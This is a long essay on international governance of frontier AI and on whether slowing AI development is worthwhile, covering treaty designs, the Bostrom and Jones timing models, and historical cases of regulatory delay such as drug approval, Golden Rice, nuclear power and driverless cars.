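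The civil aviation model gives countries a practical reason to comply. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits whether each country's regulator can enforce them. Other countries can restrict flights by airlines from a state with poor oversight. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, applies this model to AI, proposing an organisation that would certify national jurisdictions and leave each government to regulate its own companies. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to them.

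Certification is attractive because it needs no world police force and relatively little intrusion into laboratories. But it has two large weaknesses. It covers only civilian AI, so a military programme could continue at full speed. It also depends on members being willing to give up the products of a country that stays outside. Few governments would find that easy if the country were the United States, because so many of their businesses use American models.

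A stronger regime would include inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which visits nuclear sites, compares what it finds with what the state has declared, and can report a violation to the Security Council. A similar agency for AI would count advanced chips and check how their owners used them, although it is disputed whether it could do this reliably. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional treaty that combines inspection with a power to stop development. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of its models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause the work if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would therefore do little to slow companies that manage risk carefully.

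If the leading countries built their most capable models together in a joint laboratory, none would need to rush for fear of falling behind, and they could share the results. But this would slow development only if the members closed or restricted their own frontier projects, since the laboratory would otherwise be one more competitor. Scher and colleagues doubt that starting with a joint laboratory would be safe, because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and an international body would be no better able to do it than a company. They do think one could have a role later, possibly as a condition for lifting a ban.

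Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most forceful case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. They would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 outside international monitoring. If their premise is correct, a slower race only postpones the disaster. People who think alignment is difficult but manageable can object that a ban gives up much medical and scientific progress to avoid a danger that careful testing might have caught.

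Governments have started to combine these designs. In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led an appeal signed by leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A model's abilities would trigger a response, as in Amodei's proposed law, but the response would be a meeting of states. The signatories include Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

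### Inside the draft agreement

The MIRI draft is the most detailed plan for a ban. It sets two thresholds for the total computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow smaller runs without permission.

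The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025, when the team wrote the draft. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so training either again would break the agreement. People could keep using existing models. The team chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic.

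To prevent secret training, the agreement would ban clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at about half its peak speed on low-precision arithmetic performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A small university group could therefore keep working without inspectors, but breaking the ban with a legal cluster would take a long time. Larger clusters could operate in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check that their owners were running existing models and not training prohibited new ones.

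The draft's most controversial part is its restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them. Better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After one year at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. After a little more than four years, a run small enough to need no permission could match the largest run that the agreement now allows.

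Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in computing power on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If AI helped researchers cut computing needs ninefold a year, the unmonitored runs would catch up in just over two years. A government could keep lowering the thresholds, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The paper describes that as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

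The coalition would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would exempt narrower uses such as self-driving cars. The team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, which would make interviews and whistleblower programmes more practical. For the medium-sized training runs that remained legal, inspectors could allow only methods on an approved list.

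An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. The council could expand, but few parties would have a vote on changes so that it could act quickly. Countries in the agreement would deny chips and chip-making equipment to those outside it. They would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project.

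This arrangement fits the balance of power better than the argument from fairness. The two countries most responsible for the race would decide what everyone else could build, and Barbados would have no more say than it has now. Under the proposal, other members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those are real benefits, but a small state might prefer a vote.

The ban could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. The authors think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They reject the idea that AI could soon do the alignment research for us, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

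They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US lead, hurt investors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. On the risk of abuse, they argue that the present course is worse because it might leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is fair for the world as a whole, but it will not reassure a computer scientist in a police state whose government could use the agreement to justify monitoring AI researchers.

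The draft has also aged quickly. When the team published it in November 2025, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that a ban on training would no longer be enough once someone had trained a model that could substantially automate AI research. Governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would be far more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to this point but has not yet reached it.

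In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a domestic counterpart to the ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Such a law could implement the American side of a treaty. Without a treaty, only the US would pause, and the MIRI team expects that to gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company catches up.

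### What governments have agreed so far

Diplomatic interest in AI has grown much faster than diplomatic agreement. At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every country. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. They can voice their views at the Dialogue, but it has no authority over companies.

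The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on November 23. More than 250 delegates from governments, companies, universities and other groups attended, as 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. At the summit, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, and help for countries that lack the means to apply them.

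Guterres also said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". This clearly states the case for pacing, but nothing on his list would make a company slow down. If independent evaluators found a model unsafe, the framework would still need someone with the power to stop its developer. In The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), the news agency AFP described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

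The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Any agency that tracked chips would have to monitor these pools too, but it could offer access to them as a reward for joining the regime.

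The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security contains more specific promises. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced it on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as the first signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

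Signatory companies promise to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, to disclose known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories will together build a public repository of test results. They also say legal frameworks should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, which is close to what Mottley wants.

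The Call sets no common limit on risk, however, and the French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). It requires companies to be able to switch a model off but does not specify when they must do so. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, had not signed when the meeting ended, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. Neither had Google or Meta, which both build frontier models.

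Macron has suggested giving the Call more force by making acceptance of its principles a condition for access to markets. That would turn a declaration into something like Trager's certification plan, and Google and Meta would find it hard to ignore if the signatories acted together. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. That would put the question directly to the United States and China.

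Both powers have shown that they will sign an agreement if it is general enough. They were among 86 countries that called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI at a summit in New Delhi, but the statement contained no concrete commitments to regulate (AFP, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, The Daily Tribune). So far, agreements that demand more have covered less of frontier AI development.

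In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Chinese officials have emphasised common rules and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries. Wider access addresses the complaint about unequal shares more directly than the Paris Call does. But it would not necessarily slow AI development, and China's refusal to slow down suggests that Beijing does not intend the organisation to do so. A second institution could also let governments choose whichever rules they found less demanding.

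### Who would give the body its authority?

The bodies that include everyone have no power over frontier AI, while the draft agreement gives that power to two governments. Landemore and Tang want a third source of authority, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. They were among those who suggested a global version for AI in Fortune (2023), citing a European Union exercise based on four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens.

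Their 2026 argument follows from the stag hunt, in which countries will hold back if they can see others doing the same. This requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Embedded evaluators provide some of the verification, but AI companies choose them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their reports. An assembly that belongs to no company or state might be easier to believe.

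A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had described how a global process might work. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months. Smaller groups would then debate the draft online, with AI programs as facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

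The quick stage comes first because a full deliberation would take years, and the most dangerous models may arrive sooner. Landemore admits that this stage has weaknesses. Chatbot users do not represent humanity, and she cites an investigation by The Economist which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries it compared. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own products, which anyone worried about regulatory capture will find hard to accept, even as a temporary step.

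The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it. She adds that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable compute arrangements. Governments would have to impose those penalties, so the assembly would need the support of the states whose rivalry it is supposed to overcome.

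An assembly of ordinary people is well placed to decide how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress, and a limit they had helped to choose would be harder to dismiss as a plot by the leading companies. But the members could not count chips or tell whether a laboratory was hiding a training run, so they would depend on inspectors. Beijing would also have to trust the assembly, which is less likely when the proposal comes from a serving Taiwanese official. Even with a different sponsor, the organisers would need to show that Chinese members could speak freely.

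## The case against slowing AI, and what delay costs

Opponents of a slowdown think delay would do more harm than it would prevent. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the industry should develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). He put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero and called predictions of extinction irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, 2026).

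Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that a few weeks earlier Huang had told companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. That advice is compatible with his later position if each company judges its own situation. But nobody can show that the risk is exactly zero, and Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who accused Amodei of regulatory capture, does not mind if companies slow down. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and do so, since they are the frontier. But he opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and creating an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to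 ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Product liability makes a company pay for the harm its products cause, so no regulator has to guess the right speed in advance. From December 9, 2026, the European Union's strict liability rules will cover standalone software, and an injured person will not have to prove that its maker was negligent. But nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a court can collect only what a company owns. If a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the expected loss to a company worth $1 trillion is at most $1 billion.

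### Why a central limit worries its opponents

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) makes the general case that people should be free to experiment with new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to prove that the technology would do serious harm. That standard allows limits on AI, and the dispute is partly about whether Amodei and others have met it.

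Writers in this tradition think that even honest, competent regulators tend to delay too much. Officials who approve a harmful product will see its victims on the news, but they will rarely see the people a delayed product would have saved, because those people do not know what they missed.

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to choose a rate. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather the scattered facts on which good economic decisions depend. For example, a hospital's staff know things an official in the capital does not, such as which of their tasks a model could safely take over. This is a strong argument against a single speed limit on adoption. It is weaker against a limit on frontier development, because a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge and embedded evaluators could collect much of it. Those companies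 don't know the right rate either, but they already choose one, and other people share the risk.

Slowing AI could also concentrate power, because an authority able to stop any training run could favour its friends or keep the best models for its own army. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a ban with an exemption for national security would push work into the military, where there is less oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. He also warns that enforcing a pause could require a system of control that makes society more totalitarian.

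A pause might also never end. At each planned launch date, the people in charge could find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if they were neither old nor sick. Competition would usually prevent this, but a tightly enforced global ban would eliminate it. Bostrom adds that such a ban might avoid some of the militarisation that national bans with exemptions would cause. A race can also concentrate power, in whichever company or government wins it.

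Finally, under central control, one regulator's mistake affects every country. Suppose ten countries decide independently whether to allow a technology, and each has a 20% chance of deciding wrongly. If one of them bans a safe medicine, the others will probably allow it, and their results will expose the mistake. A single world regulator with the same error rate would deprive everyone of the medicine 20% of the time. But separate decisions are riskier for a technology that could kill people everywhere, because the chance that at least one of the ten countries wrongly allows it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Separate regulators work well when each country can contain the harm from its own mistakes, which may not be true of the most capable AI.

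### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper surprised many of his readers, because the philosopher's earlier work had done much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI. He asks what timing for superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive, and compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that acted as its makers intended might prevent most of those deaths.

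His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If new medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

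Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The result depends heavily on the medical gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life before it, the threshold would rise to 67%.

These thresholds do not mean that anyone should accept a 90% risk when a short wait would reduce it. Bostrom's second model therefore adds safety research, which cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime.

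Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk decays continuously at the rate r = −ln(1 − g). Starting from an initial risk p₀, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). At that point, the safety gained by waiting a little longer no longer makes up for the people who would die in the meantime. The formula gives these waiting times:

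| Initial risk of extinction | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait in the model is often a few years. It is short when safety research is fast, because the work is soon finished. When research is very slow, there may be no wait at all, because most people alive today would die before it helped them. This second result is hard to accept, since with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to take that risk immediately.

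Bostrom then changes other assumptions. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, so he gives extra years less value when a life is already long, which lengthens the wait. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the wait, unless life after the launch would be so much better that people became impatient. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

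### A short pause, late in development

The second model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects it to improve fastest once researchers have the dangerous system to study. They can then test the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the research, whereas before they can study only weaker systems and theories about what might come later. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

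On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists but before its full deployment. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to start this productive period of safety research sooner. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An early pause uses up time when safety research achieves less, and if nothing bad happens, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would matter more.

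The length of a delay should depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and testers examine it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads last only a few months, which is shorter than the best pause in many of his models. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, he thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle.

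This advice is closer to gradual pacing than to Huang's position. Amodei's waiting period would also give evaluators time with a new model just after training. The main difference is that Amodei would repeat the wait for each much stronger model, whereas Bostrom's plan requires someone to recognise when the decisive system has arrived. Developers could easily miss that moment if capabilities grew gradually. Bostrom accepts that a single launch date is a simplification, but it is a risky one if a model can do serious damage during internal use, before launch.

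### Whose interests count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who have already been born, so it gives no weight to the later generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Häggström, who also criticised Amodei's proposals, makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He finds the omission strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the vast number of people who might live in the future.

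A small change to the model shows how much this omission matters. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each year, the best wait for people alive today is 2.6 years, which leaves a 3.4% risk at launch. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 8.3 years, and the risk would fall to about 0.06%, more than fifty times lower.

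Häggström also objects that the model counts years of good life and mostly ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The objection fits Bostrom's own comparison to surgery, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's consent.

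Bostrom replies that he considers this way of valuing lives one of several that deserve some weight, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each implies on its own. He also argues that governments already put the interests of their current citizens far ahead of those of people who might live in the distant future. He notes that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. These are fair defences of the exercise, but they do not justify basing policy on its results.

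Some critics doubt the medical assumptions, though Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend life a great deal. Others argue that ordinary medical research might achieve much of the same benefit, or that only a few people would receive the treatments. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait but notes that progress has been slow.

The size of the medical gains affects the timing as well as the thresholds. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months if superintelligence extends life expectancy to 1,400 years, but nearly 11 years if life expectancy rises only to 60. A person who accepts Bostrom's ethics but expects modest medical progress could therefore support a long pause.

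### How much risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones analyzes the trade-off in terms of income. In his first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year that society uses it. Jones calls these risk figures made up and uses them only to show what the answer depends on.

He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. In his model, society should keep using AI as long as the growth rate divided by the risk is greater than six. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio is 10, so society should continue. If the risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, so society should stop at once.

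People value their lives more as they become richer, so even in the first case they should eventually stop using AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. One common assumption, logarithmic utility, is that each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society would then use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses value faster (a risk aversion of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction.

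In Jones's second model, extinction is a single gamble at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. Even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Longer life loses value more slowly than extra money does, and it directly offsets the risk of death.

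Huang's case for speed is therefore much weaker if it is mainly about wealth than if it is about medicine. If AI brings no medical gains, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as people care more about future generations, but if it does bring them, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because later generations would live longer too. That result is as much a reason to be cautious about the method as an argument for speed. Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, since each individual faces the same odds. Jones notes that many people would want to be more careful about extinction.

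In later work he assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The US government values a life at around $10 million when it sets safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

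In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with a 1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, usually because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

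All of this counts only people alive today, so a person can share Bostrom's focus on existing people and still want far more safety work than companies now do. Some of that work could proceed without slowing AI. Delay is worthwhile only when safety needs time that money cannot replace, such as months spent observing a new system.

### New drugs after 1962

These models cannot show how much harm regulatory delay has done in practice. The best-studied case began with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 the US Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviewed drugs for safety, and its reviewer Frances Kelsey had used that power to keep thalidomide off the American market.

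Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 US drug amendments to about 16 afterwards. William Wardell, a pharmacologist who popularised the term "drug lag", found that between 1962 and 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

The law explains only part of the decline. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, regulation roughly halved the productivity of American research. Fewer new drugs also did not always mean fewer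 good ones. The FDA had about 3,400 older products reviewed and found that roughly 1,000 did not work as claimed.

The lives lost to delay are just as hard to count. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Related drugs did save many heart patients, so Wardell was right about the type of drug, though practolol was a bad example of it.

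Central control did cause part of this delay, since one agency decided for the whole country. But Congress later reduced the delay without abolishing the agency, by letting the FDA charge companies fees from 1992 and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000. An AI regulator with too few experts could cause a similar backlog. Wardell could measure the American lag only because Britain had its own regulator, and under a single world agency he would have had nothing to compare.

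### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill young children. The rice's inventors announced it in 2000, but no country approved it for commercial planting until the Philippines did in 2021. In 2024 a Philippine appeals court revoked the permit after farmers' groups and Greenpeace challenged it.

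Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), estimated that a decade's delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India alone. Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready early in the decade. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers did not announce one with up to 23 times as much until 2005. Breeders then had to move the trait into local varieties. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argue in *Disembedding Grain* (2017) that technical problems, including poor yields in field trials, explain much of the delay. Meanwhile, other programmes improved Filipino children's vitamin A levels, which reduced the benefit the rice could have brought.

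Regulation still slowed work on the rice, because researchers had to spend years on safety files and could not freely test plants outdoors. But developers needed separate permission from each country rather than from one central authority, and in the Philippines a court could undo what the regulator had approved. One agency whose approval counted everywhere might have been faster. Central control can replace many national barriers with one, although its opponents usually imagine it as an extra barrier.

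### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most expensive of these cases and the hardest to interpret. In *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared building costs in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. American reactors begun in the mid-1960s cost around $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Those still under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost between $1,800 and $11,000. New safety rules forced builders to redesign plants they had already started, and each month of delay added interest on top of these costs.

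Burning coal instead of using nuclear power also killed people. Peter Lang estimated in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates* (2017) that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from air pollution, if its early growth and falling costs had continued. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it extends a short boom over several decades. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973 and borrowing became more expensive.

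Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the costs item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). Indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules and low productivity on building sites both contributed.

Centralisation cannot be the main explanation, because some of the most centralised nuclear programmes did best. In France, a state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs in about 15 years. South Korea's state-controlled utility also repeated designs, and its costs fell by about half. The United States had one federal safety regulator but many utilities, each ordering its own design variations. The regulator did the most damage by changing the rules during construction, which is a good reason to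 tell AI companies what a threshold requires before they start a training run.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars may now be the clearest case in which delaying AI leads to deaths. Waymo, Google's sister company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Nearly 40,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so even a much smaller improvement would matter if it applied to most driving.

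In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared introducing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In many of their scenarios, introducing them earlier saved hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades, partly because the cars improved with use.

Waymo's figure comes from the company's own analysis, and the comparison depends on finding human drivers who face similar roads and conditions. It also covers injuries and provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 fatal accidents or deaths per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million miles, which is too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a much lower rate. The cars also operate in selected places, mostly on city streets, and their record there may not hold on freeways or snowy country roads.

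In November 2026, according to the same Fortune report, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its freeway rides nationwide. Its city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week. Restricting the cars only where they had failed sacrifices much less of the service than keeping them off every road until they are faultless.

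Most of the earlier delay was technical. Google began its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009 and opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until 2023, so regulation added some delay there. But individual states made most of these decisions, and Arizona's early permission gave California several years of evidence about how the cars behaved.

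## Whether past technologies spread gradually, and whether anyone planned it

Most major technologies took decades to spread, and driverless cars also took years to reach the public. Supporters of gradual pacing can argue that slowing AI would therefore only restore the usual rate. But hardly anyone chose that rate; firms and households held back because change was expensive and difficult, and AI may remove some of the difficulty.

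### How long technologies took to arrive

The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, in which the economists Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, an interval called the adoption lag.

Records often begin long after a technology has reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer when it arrived. After allowing for the size and wealth of the economy, use of a new technology tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. If use is still growing quickly in one country when growth has slowed in others, the technology probably arrived there later. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the method estimates that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in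 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

These estimates are rough. In a longer draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average adoption lag at 47 years, but they excluded nearly a third of their country-technology pairs because the estimates implausibly placed adoption more than ten years before invention. The median lag was 35 years, lower than the average because some countries waited a very long time. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend began long before computers.

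A newer study from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, find an average lag of 41 years, with large differences between technologies:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 years |
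| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
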